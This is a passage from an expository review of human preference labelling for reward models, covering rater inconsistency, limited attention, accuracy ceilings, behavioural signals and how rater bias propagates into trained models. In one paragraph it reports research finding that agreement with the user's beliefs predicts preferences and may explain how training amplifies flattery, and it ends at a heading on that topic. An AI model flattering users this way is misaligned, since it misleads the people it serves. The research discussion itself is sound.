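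It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from expertise or background. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the votes that most influenced model rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models, removing two votes out of more than 57,000 changed the top-ranked model. A ranking from expert raters did not change until the researchers removed 83 of 2,575 votes, according to MIT's *Study*, a news article about the work. The researchers suspect that expertise and better prompts explain the difference, but the two groups did not judge the same pairs, and a few votes can change a close race for first place whoever casts them.

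Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal traits predict how inconsistent a rater is. They used PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This result is about consistency, so these traits could still affect which response a rater prefers.

The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the least consistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The way consistency is measured may explain part of its link with higher ratings. Two ratings count as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, and a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will rarely give two ratings that far apart.

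### Unwritten goals, instructions and payment

The same request for an overview can come from someone who wants three lines to settle an argument or someone who wants two pages to prepare a lesson. The closest evidence on such goals comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, the same model wrote one response with access to nine entries from that person's memory profile and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised response 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9% of the time. When the instructions urged it to use personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

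So a record of someone's job, tastes and past requests did not, on average, make up for what the query left out. But this experiment varied the responses, not the goal. To measure the goal's effect directly, researchers would give people different goals and have them compare the same two responses. No published preference-labelling study appears to have done that.

Instructions differ between projects and sometimes between parts of one project. In the 2025 NVIDIA data, Scale AI managed the general, science and coding tasks, and another vendor, Translated, managed the multilingual ones. Verdicts in the first three groups clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while the multilingual verdicts clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection,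 were easier and produced more similar responses. Neither explanation fits all of their data, because the coding prompts came from the same older collection and still received strong verdicts, and Scale AI also managed the 2024 project, where verdicts clustered in the middle.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists payment among the open questions about preference data, along with whether labels made at work apply to ordinary users and whether raters follow the instructions or their own values. Researchers have not yet measured how payment affects preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose rater stress as another source of bias, but researchers have not measured its effect either.

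### The same rater and the same pair, twice

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

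In the running example, a rater with p = 0.8 repeats their earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is close to the overall figure. The comparison is inexact because participants could also answer "about the same", and changing from a preference to a tie counted as a change.

Repeated labels from the same rater give the variance of the bias term b only when combined with the pool's vote share on the same pairs. The memory study doesn't provide that share because each participant judged responses to their own queries. The NVIDIA projects have several raters per pair but don't report repeated labels from the same rater.

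People can also change their minds when they score one response at a time. In PRISM, a data set of such scores, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical response two scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a stock greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classify 25 of these cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion to report. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these numbers do not show how common the problem is. Scores can also drift while rankings stay fixed, for instance if a rater grows stricter with every response.

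The task also matters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were and later judged some of the pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated answer was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Wu tested how firmly people hold these preferences. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Many then praised the response they had rejected. The result shows that people do not hold their reasons firmly, but not that their original choices were arbitrary, because they made those choices before the swap. Some may also have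 noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

Aggregate preferences can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human choices between responses with differently placed advertisements and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. Noise in individual choices averages out in this test, but a bias that most raters share would appear in both halves and leave the reliability high.

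### Limited attention

Some differences between responses take much longer to find than others. Anyone can see that an answer is in the wrong language, but finding a wrong drug dose in a long answer may require a reference book. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing y as

logit p = η + aΔ\*.

Here Δ\* is the lead that y would have if the rater took in everything relevant and judged it as the developer intends. The attention multiplier a, which is never negative, measures how much of that lead affects the choice. The default η covers order, format and anything else that attracts the rater to a response regardless of its merit.

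If the text part of the log-odds is Δ\*, the logit-scale bias is β = η + (a − 1)Δ\*. When a is below 1, this bias lowers the better response's chance of winning, and it grows with that response's lead. A response with a lead of 3 would win 95% of the time based on the text alone. With a = 0.2 and no default (η = 0), β is −2.4 and the response wins 65% of the time.

The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how much information is worth acquiring. The rater maximises the expected value of the choice minus a penalty, κ, for each unit of information. The resulting log-odds have this form with a = 1/κ, so raters give little attention to differences that are hard to check. Xing derives this for a rater facing one particular set of facts and uses the general formula as an approximation.

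A nearly even vote can therefore mean either that the responses are close in quality or that the difference between them is hard to see. Suppose one pair has a true lead of 0.2 and raters read it with a = 1. Another pair has a true lead of 4, but the flaw in the worse response is so hard to find that a = 0.05. Without defaults, both pairs have log-odds of 0.2, and 55% of raters pick the better response in each. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a lead of 0.2, which is correct for the first pair but far too low for the second.

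Xing proves a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs to tell which response is better. For an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 82 labels on either of these pairs. If raters read the second pair with a = 1, the better response would win 98% of the votes, and one label would be enough. More careful reading would not help with the first pair, because raters already read it carefully. For small leads, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

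When a vote is evenly split, each label is as unpredictable as a coin flip, but it can still carry little information about the true lead. Suppose that lead is equally likely to be 4 or −4. One label carries 0.87 bits about which it is when a = 1, but only 0.007 bits when a = 0.05.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three responses to one query have true scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters find it easy to see that B is better than C and hard to see that A is better than either. At one setting Xing considers, the numbers are as follows:

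| Pair | True lead | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better response | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In each pair, most voters prefer the better response. If the developer collects equally many votes on each pair and fits one score per response, the loss is lowest when each response's fitted win probabilities add up to the same total as its observed shares of the vote. The totals are 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for A and 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 for B. With C's score set to 0, the fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11. B scores higher because it beats C by a wide margin, even though A is better and most voters prefer A to B.

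Xing's general version uses log-odds of ε, ε and 5ε for a small number ε. Near zero the logistic curve is almost straight, so matching the totals reduces to two linear equations for the scores x of A and y of B:

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε.

They give x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B again ranks above A. More votes in the same proportions would not change this, since the calculation already assumes the exact vote shares. If a much larger share of the votes compared A with B, A would return to the top, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developer chooses to compare. If raters gave equal attention to all three pairs, the fitted scores would be proportional to the true ones and the order would be correct.

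Like random answering, attention affects b only when it varies between raters or occasions. It doesn't vary in this example, so the hidden part of A's lead belongs only to b\*.

Nobody has yet measured a directly in preference labelling, and votes alone can't separate it from η and the true lead, just as they can't separate g\* from b\*. Xing instead looks for a side effect, log-odds that don't add up to zero around a cycle. In the example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores fits them exactly. Xing tested for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only sampling noise could cause them (p = 0.008).

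This is good evidence that a single score per model doesn't fit the votes, but weak evidence about attention, because pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles, as Xing acknowledges. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result weakened to p = 0.06.

Attention is easier to study where the experimenter knows the right answer. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in closeness changed the log-odds of a choice six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive, though eyesight and effort contribute to this as well as attention. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gives some information about the size of a difference, while a single choice gives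 very little. It is unclear how far this applies to long texts, where a rater who misses a hidden flaw may also decide quickly.

A better layout can make differences easier to find. *DxHF* (2025) describes a screen that breaks each response into single claims, links corresponding claims and fades less relevant ones. 160 people each made five comparisons with this screen and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the labels in an existing data set 66.3% of the time with the new screen and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among people who were not fully certain of their answers. Participants spent 18 seconds longer on each comparison with the new screen, so the extra time may account for some of the improvement. The existing labels came from earlier raters using an ordinary screen, so if those raters missed a flaw, someone who found it with the new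 screen would be counted as wrong.

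## How much of a preference can be predicted from the text alone?

A model that reads only the query and the responses has to make the same prediction for every rater who compares them. If raters choose differently, the model will be wrong about some of them, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. Its accuracy ceiling, the highest share of choices it could predict correctly, depends only on g.

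### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a model guesses y with probability q and y′ otherwise. Its guess matches the rater's choice with probability qg + (1 − q)(1 − g). This is linear in q, so the model does best by always guessing y if g is above 0.5 and y′ if g is below. The best possible accuracy on that pair is max(g, 1 − g), and the ceiling for a data set is the average of max(g, 1 − g) over its pairs.

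In the running example g is 0.6, so a model given only the text can be right at most 60% of the time. A model also given b could predict y for the raters with p = 0.8 and be right 80% of the time, and predict y′ for those with p = 0.4 and be right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 70%, and the remaining 30% error comes from choice noise.

Knowing b raises accuracy only for raters whose p is on the other side of 0.5 from g, because the best guess stays the same for everyone else. If half the raters had p = 0.7 and the other half had p = 0.5, knowing b would leave the best accuracy at 60% but lower the log loss used in training from 0.673 to 0.652 per label. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore miss part of the residual.

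The table compares four pools of raters, all with g = 0.6.

| Pool | Best accuracy from text | Best accuracy from text and b | Two different raters agree | One rater repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Half at 0.7, half at 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 52% | 54% |
| Half at 0.8, half at 0.4 | 60% | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% at 1, 40% at 0 | 60% | 100% | 52% | 100% |

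These ceilings apply when the model predicts the choice of one randomly drawn rater. Many data sets instead record the majority vote of a panel, which is easier to predict because individual differences partly cancel. With g = 0.6, the majority favours y 65% of the time in a panel of three, 68% in a panel of five and about 98% in a panel of 101. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had to predict individual choices or majority votes.

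### Why rater agreement is a different number

A text model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other. In the table, two raters agree 52% of the time, while a text model can reach 60%. A second rater is a poor predictor of the first because the second rater's choice contains its own residual and choice noise, whereas a model can predict the more popular response every time.

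If d is the distance of g from 0.5, the ceiling on a pair is 0.5 + d, and two raters agree with probability g² + (1 − g)², which equals 0.5 + 2d². Since d is at most 0.5, 2d² is never larger than d, so agreement is a lower bound on the ceiling. The two are equal only when the raters are evenly split or unanimous. The average of d over pairs also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which gives an upper bound. If average agreement is A, the average ceiling lies between A and 0.5 + √((A − 0.5)/2).

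In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts labelling the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and a model that writes scoring criteria for each query correctly predicted 65.7% of the held-out preferences. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on prediction accuracy and concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

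By the formula above, agreement of 71.4% is compatible with any ceiling from 71.4% to 82.7%, so the model may be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the ceiling. The ceiling is lowest if the experts are unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest if every pair has an 83–17 split. If the test labels are majority votes of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92%. A third expert doesn't narrow the range, because all three agree with probability 1 − 3g(1 − g) and any given two agree with probability 1 − 2g(1 − g), so both rates depend only on g(1 − g).

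Another shortcut is to estimate max(g, 1 − g) by the larger share of the votes on each pair. This estimate averages 0.741 in *TASTE* (2026), a data set where five designers judged pairs of AI-generated graphic designs. The paper correctly notes that a model can beat this figure by committing to an answer where a typical rater would be undecided. But the larger share of a small panel's votes overstates the ceiling. If all five designers had flipped coins, the larger share would still have averaged 0.69, although no model could have predicted a single vote better than chance. The true ceiling for one designer's vote is probably well below 0.741.

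### Estimating how much error a better model could remove

Part of a model's error is unavoidable. This part, called the floor, equals one minus the ceiling. A better model of the same text could remove the rest. How hard it is to separate the two parts depends on the measure of error.

The irreducible error is easy to estimate for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. If a model predicts m for a pair, its expected Brier score is (g − m)² + g(1 − g), and a better model can reduce only the first term. Two different raters disagree with probability 2g(1 − g), so half their disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate of the second term. This requires only two labels per pair, provided there are many pairs. In the running example, a model that predicts 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Raters disagree 48% of the time, so the lowest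 possible expected score is 0.24, and the remaining 0.01 is the squared error in the model's probability.

Repeated labels from the same rater would give a lower floor, 0.20 in the example. No text model could reach that floor, because the floor leaves out the variance of b.

The ceiling on accuracy is harder to estimate because it depends on the average of d, which isn't a polynomial in g. A result by Tian and colleagues on repeated coin flips implies that a few labels per pair determine only the first few moments of g. Many different ceilings are consistent with the same moments.

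*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the error floor for GoEmotions, a collection of short texts in which about 3.4 people per text chose the emotions it expressed. With seven categories, the estimated floor was 0.258 using the raw vote shares and 0.391 with a standard correction for small samples. A widely used classifier had an error of 0.388, so a better model could reduce the error by 0.13 according to the first estimate, but not at all according to the second.

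Using the same votes to estimate the floor and score the model makes the problem worse, because the estimate then fits chance variation in those votes. Inoshita therefore split each text's annotators into two groups, estimated the floor from one and scored the classifier on the other. The estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable still ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and on how the calculation treated careless labels. (A share above 100% means that the floor estimate was too high.) Under the most cautious settings, Inoshita could conclude only that at least a third of the error was unavoidable. The study used emotion labels rather than preferences between AI responses, but preference data with three labels per pair have the same problem.

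A small reduction in overall error can also hide a large improvement in the estimate of g. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) models how hotel guests combine ratings of qualities such as cleanliness and location into an overall score. Its method cut the reducible error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, but the improvement was small relative to the noise in the ratings. For reward models, reducible error matters most because the final training step uses the scores themselves.

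Several public data sets have the repeated labels needed for these estimates. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) prepared four of them, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, with 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each. It trained reward models on the vote shares instead of a single winner for each comparison.

### How close current reward models come

No text model can exceed the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy possible from the text alone, so any text model's accuracy on new data is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. Comparing models on the same pairs is therefore informative even without repeated labels.

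*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on human votes from Arena, the current name of Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties.

| Prompts | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, the proprietary model predicted about 75% of the votes and the public one about 62%. Both models read the same text, so missing information about the voters can't explain the 13-point gap. At least a third of the public model's 38% error was therefore not due to disagreement between people. Someone who had tested only that model might have blamed disagreement for most of the error.

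An older benchmark, PPE Preference, shows the same spread. It contains 16,038 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena (*S2J*, 2025). *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.4%, 57.6% and 43.3% for three open reward models on its Chinese part. The last figure is worse than chance, so that model must have learned something that conflicts with these voters' preferences.

The proprietary model in *DualEval* still mispredicted a quarter of the votes. It is unknown how many of these a better text model could predict, because normally only one visitor judges each Arena pair. Without repeat votes on the same pair, there is no estimate of the lowest error rate such a model could reach. The high figure for mathematics suggests that this limit varies by subject. The experts who compared research reports also agreed more on law and regulation (a chance-corrected score of 0.503) than on the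 arts (0.348).

The ceiling also depends on who votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena data reflect people's decisions to use the site and to vote. Visitors with no clear preference can leave without voting, which would remove some of the least predictable choices. Dropping ties also removes some of them. The 75% may therefore overstate how well the same model would predict the preferences of everyone who reads a pair of responses.

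### Gains from features computed from the text

Adding inputs to a reward model sometimes raises its accuracy. If a program computes those inputs from the text alone (x, y and y′), they add no new information, so the highest accuracy achievable from the text stays the same. The gain shows that the original model wasn't using all the predictive information in the text.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference data set from the AI company Anthropic. Each feature took the value −1, 0 or +1, and a logistic regression on these values correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same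 data, had reached about 72%. Agreement with the user's own beliefs was among the most predictive features, which may help explain how training can amplify flattery.

Two very different methods may both have reached 71–72% because that is the most that can be predicted from the text, or because they missed the same things. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) obtained 68.9% on HH-RLHF with 14 expert-designed features and 68.1% with 50 features proposed by a language model. Just five of the proposed features gave 63.6%. On SHP, a set of human-written answers, the 14 expert features reached 65.9% and the 50 proposed ones 67.9%.

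A much higher figure for HH-RLHF comes from Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They took ten language models and gave each one four extra inputs: the length of the response, a toxicity score, a marker for refusals and a measure of how similar the response is to the query. Accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for every model. For the best one the steps were as follows:

| Inputs | Accuracy |
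|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal marker | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

If this result holds up, the highest possible accuracy on HH-RLHF is at least 83%, and the earlier models were at least ten points below that. There are reasons to wait for a replication. Chosen responses were only 16 characters longer than rejected ones on average, out of about 950, so it is surprising that length alone adds three points. The comparison with Sharma and colleagues is also inexact, because Oprea and Bâra used the whole data set, including the part about harmful requests, where a toxicity score probably helps more.

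*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic gaze improves a reward model. It used models that predict, from a text, how long a typical reader would look at each word, and gave the reward model these predictions along with the text. It did not track the eyes of the people who compared the responses, although the word "gaze" may suggest information about them. On OASST1, a crowdsourced set of conversations, accuracy rose from about 66% to 70–71% with the better settings, and on HelpSteer2 from about 54% to as much as 62%. The test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of more than two points.

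*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refined the method by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because people take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at. English readers take in more to the right than to the left, so the width of the spread on each side was learned separately in training. With one version of Llama 3, an open language model, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. A spread with equal widths reached 74.2%, so matching the asymmetry of human reading explains little of the gain. Steadier training may explain more, since the standard deviation of accuracy across six runs fell from 4.9 points to 1.3.

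The gaze and toxicity predictors were trained on data about people, so they add information about how readers in general respond to a text, which the reward model might lack. Their predictions are the same whoever the rater is, so they can improve the estimate of g but provide no information about b.

Lee and colleagues also suggest why HelpSteer2 is harder than the other data sets they used. OASST1 has about 2.8 responses per query, and they kept only the best-rated and worst-rated ones. HelpSteer2 nearly always has only two, so they had to use the only pair available. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a lead of 0.5 has a ceiling of 62%, and a pair with a lead of 2 has one of 88%. Researchers can raise the ceiling by ten or twenty points by choosing pairs that are further apart, even with the same raters.

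### Predicting choices from mouse and eye movements

Recordings of the actual rater contain information that the text does not. Chang and colleagues' experiment with mouse movements and gaze is the most direct attempt to measure what such recordings add.

The IFLLM data set comes from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after the researchers excluded 24 others whose written summaries were weak. The workers picked topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. In the paired setting, they saw answers from two of four widely used language models side by side and had to choose one before asking the next question. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking. The data set has 695 paired comparisons.

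Chang and colleagues then predicted the choices from different inputs. They used the first two models below without further training, and trained and tested the others on separate fifths of the data in rotation.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Text | 55.0% |
| ModernBERT base | Text | 55.5% |
| ModernBERT large | Text | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Text | 55.5% |
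| ModernBERT base | Text and 50 selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. This one uses the lengths of the query and the answers, along with summaries of the worker's behaviour, such as how long they looked at each answer and how far down they read.

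The headline comparison is 55% against 64%, but the 64% is too high because the researchers picked the 50 features by fitting a forest to all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without that selection, the forest reached 60.7%. With 695 comparisons, the sampling error of a single accuracy is about 1.9 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 57% to 64%. The effective sample is smaller than 695 because 27 people did 80% of the tasks. If the same worker's comparisons appeared in both the training and test data, the forest may also have learned habits that wouldn't carry over to new workers.

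The 55% figure is also not a good estimate of the text ceiling. Each trained model had only about 556 comparisons to learn from. The researchers also split each conversation into separate questions, so the text models did not see the earlier turns. For example, nobody can answer the query "What is her most important role?" without knowing who "she" is. Those earlier turns are part of x, so some of the shortfall comes from text that the models never received.

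Even so, the text alone probably could not have predicted these preferences well. Good models had written all the answers, and the workers had picked topics they did not know well, so few answers would have contained a flaw they could see. The experiment therefore measured the value of behavioural data where text is least useful. Mouse movements would add much less on pairs with a clear winner.

Even a solid gain in accuracy would not show that behaviour explains b. Chang and colleagues chose their features partly because people tend to spend longer on a response they like, in which case the preference causes the reading behaviour. Suppose every rater has p = 0.55 on some pair, so there is no residual. After choosing a response, each rater goes back to it, and 64% of the time it is the one they spend longest on. A model that sees the reading times can then predict the choice with 64% accuracy,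 although perfect knowledge of the raters beforehand would have given only 55%. The extra nine points come from observing an effect of the choice.

Some of the features may be even closer to the choice itself. Several come in two versions, one covering the whole recording and one leaving out the periods when the worker was probably entering a preference or typing the next question. The whole-recording version can include the mouse moving toward an answer box, which predicts the answer well because, like a click, it is part of entering that answer.

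How far a worker reads could also influence which answer they prefer. A worker who stops halfway through one answer may reject it for lacking a point made further down. How far they read would then be part of b, as in the earlier account of limited attention. Workers got through the left answer faster than the right one, and some barely read the answers at all. The finding that people usually prefer the answer they read further into fits both explanations. An experimenter could separate them by controlling how long each answer stays on the screen, or by using only facts fixed before the worker starts to read, such as the worker's knowledge of the topic.

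Chang and colleagues gave the forest one such input: which of the five most active workers had made each choice. It did not improve the forest's predictions, but this is weak evidence against lasting differences in taste. A worker's identity helps predict a choice between left and right only when combined with information about the two answers, and a few hundred comparisons are too few to learn each person's tastes.

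The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Training on the text model's predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on the workers' own choices raised it by 0.11. The forest without gaze features gave the largest gain, 0.35, while the more accurate forest with all 50 features gave 0.19. The training method gave more weight to confident predictions, which it couldn't do with the workers' choices, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better labels than choices.

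In a second setting, workers saw one answer at a time and said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They preferred the current answer 70% of the time, which corresponds to an offset of 0.85 on the log-odds scale. Chang and colleagues call this a strong bias and discarded choices until the two outcomes were about equally common, which left 248. On this balanced sample, the text model scored 52.4% and the best forest 62.9%. Always guessing "current" would have scored 70% on the original choices. The workers may have favoured whichever answer was in front of them, or the later answers may have suited them better because they had learned what to ask. Nobody saw the two answers in the reverse order, so we can't tell from this data which explanation is right.

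## What does a reward model learn from preferences that contain the bias?

With enough labels, a reward model learns the pool's average preference g, but developers usually want the intended preference g\*. For any text, the two differ by the average of b\*. If that average is zero, the bias makes training less efficient, but the model still learns g\*. If the average favours certain kinds of response, the model scores those responses higher, as it would if they were better.

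### A bias that averages zero

If the intended preference in the running example is also 0.6, the biases of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel, so the vote share still approaches 0.6. If each rater gives one label, the bias doesn't slow this convergence, because the label variance is 0.24 regardless of how the raters divide.

The bias does slow learning when a few people do most of the labelling. Suppose ten raters drawn from this pool each label 100 similar pairs and keep the same bias throughout. Choice noise averages out over 1,000 labels, but the bias averages out over only ten people. The variance of the vote share is 0.04/10 + 0.20/1,000 = 0.0042, so the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. With a thousand raters giving one label each, it would be 1.5 points.

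Even a bias that averages zero on the log-odds scale shrinks the differences between the reward model's scores, so a true difference of 1 may become 0.83. The better response still scores higher, but at that difference, confirming that it is better takes about one and a half times as many labels as it would without the bias.

### A bias that leans one way

Now suppose that the intended readers slightly prefer y′, with g\* = 0.49, and that something outside the text adds 0.03 on average to the chance of picking y. A rater drawn from the pool then picks y with probability 0.52. The table shows how often y, the wrong response, would receive a majority of the labels if each rater gave one label.

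| Labels on the pair | b\* averages zero | b\* averages +0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 42% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 90% |
| 10,001 | 2% | over 99.9% |

Without the lean, more labels correct the mistake. With it, they make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Preference data rarely contain the same pair twice, so a reward model pools evidence from pairs with similar features. Bias distorts the model most when it correlates with a feature the model can detect. If the extra 0.03 always fell on the longer response, for example, the model would learn a bonus for length. If it fell on some texts and a matching −0.03 fell on others, with no pattern, the model would mostly average the two away.

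Length shows such a pattern. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), raters choose the longer response in 56–63% of comparisons across open preference data sets, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. One reason is that choice noise affects the labels but not the scores. If raters picked the longer response 60% of the time regardless of its other features, the best-fitting model would score the longer response 0.405 higher in every pair. How much of this length effect is bias depends on g\*.

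Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Developers usually check a reward model against labels held back from training, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that these labels contain the same bias if they come from the same raters. On the pair in the table, a model that prefers y would match 52% of the held-back labels, so it would look better than a model that had learned the intended preference, which would match 48%.

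### From a small shift in votes to a large shift in behaviour

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow a lean of this size through the rest of training. In their model of rater strain, the average preference moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ when a fraction f of the labels is shifted by δ. If the reward model fits both probabilities exactly, the lead of y grows by

log((p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

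With p₀ = 0.5 and fδ = 0.03, this is log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. The final training step multiplies the odds of y against y′ by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty strength. The last column of the table assumes the old model produced the two responses equally often.

| λ | Factor on the odds of y | How often the new model picks y over y′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

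At λ = 1, the new model reproduces the raters' 53–47 split. A weaker penalty exaggerates that split and every other difference in score, whether or not the difference was intended.

The same shift in votes has a larger effect on lopsided pairs, because the log-odds curve is steeper there. If half the labels moved by 0.06 on a pair with p₀ = 0.9, the average would again rise by 0.03, but the lead would grow by 0.39. At λ = 0.1, this growth multiplies the odds by about 49.

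The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the bias. That rater strain causes it is a hypothesis, and the values of f and δ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under prolonged strain may favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Their evidence that data workers experience such strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

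Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also make two predictions whose failure would count against the idea. If strain matters, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, and the trained model should show the effect on queries about grief or loneliness but hardly at all on factual ones. Only companies with records of individual raters can test the first prediction. To test the second, they plan a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open language model. The pilot can show whether their measures of emotional style work, but it can't show that strained raters caused a difference, partly because GPT-4o judged the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference training.

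### Raters who share the same conditions

Raters at one vendor may share a schedule, a manager and a stream of distressing material, so their labels may err together. Suppose a cluster has n raters with one label each, every label has variance v, and any two labels have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

nv + n(n − 1)ρv = nv × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to convert a clustered sample into an equivalent number of independent answers. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in five clusters of 200. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 48 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.2, to about 25.

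The average shift is still fδ when raters are correlated, because correlation doesn't affect the expected value of an average. But correlation makes the shift harder to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of the vote share rises from 1.6 points with independent raters to 7.2 points with ρ = 0.1. A 3-point shift is therefore about two standard errors with independent raters, but less than half of one with correlated raters. Hiring more people at the same five vendors would barely help, since a cluster of any size with ρ = 0.1 provides no more information than ten independent raters.

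Correlation also makes it harder to distinguish a bias that averages zero from one that consistently favors one side. With ρ = 0.1, the clusters' vote shares on an even pair have a standard deviation of about 16 points. Even if these differences cancelled across all the vendors a developer could have hired, the average of the five it did hire would typically be about 7 points off. The reward model would learn this chance error just as it would learn a lasting bias. But 16 points is a lot of variation for one kind of pair, and nobody has measured ρ among people who compare AI responses.

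### How training can increase agreement with the user

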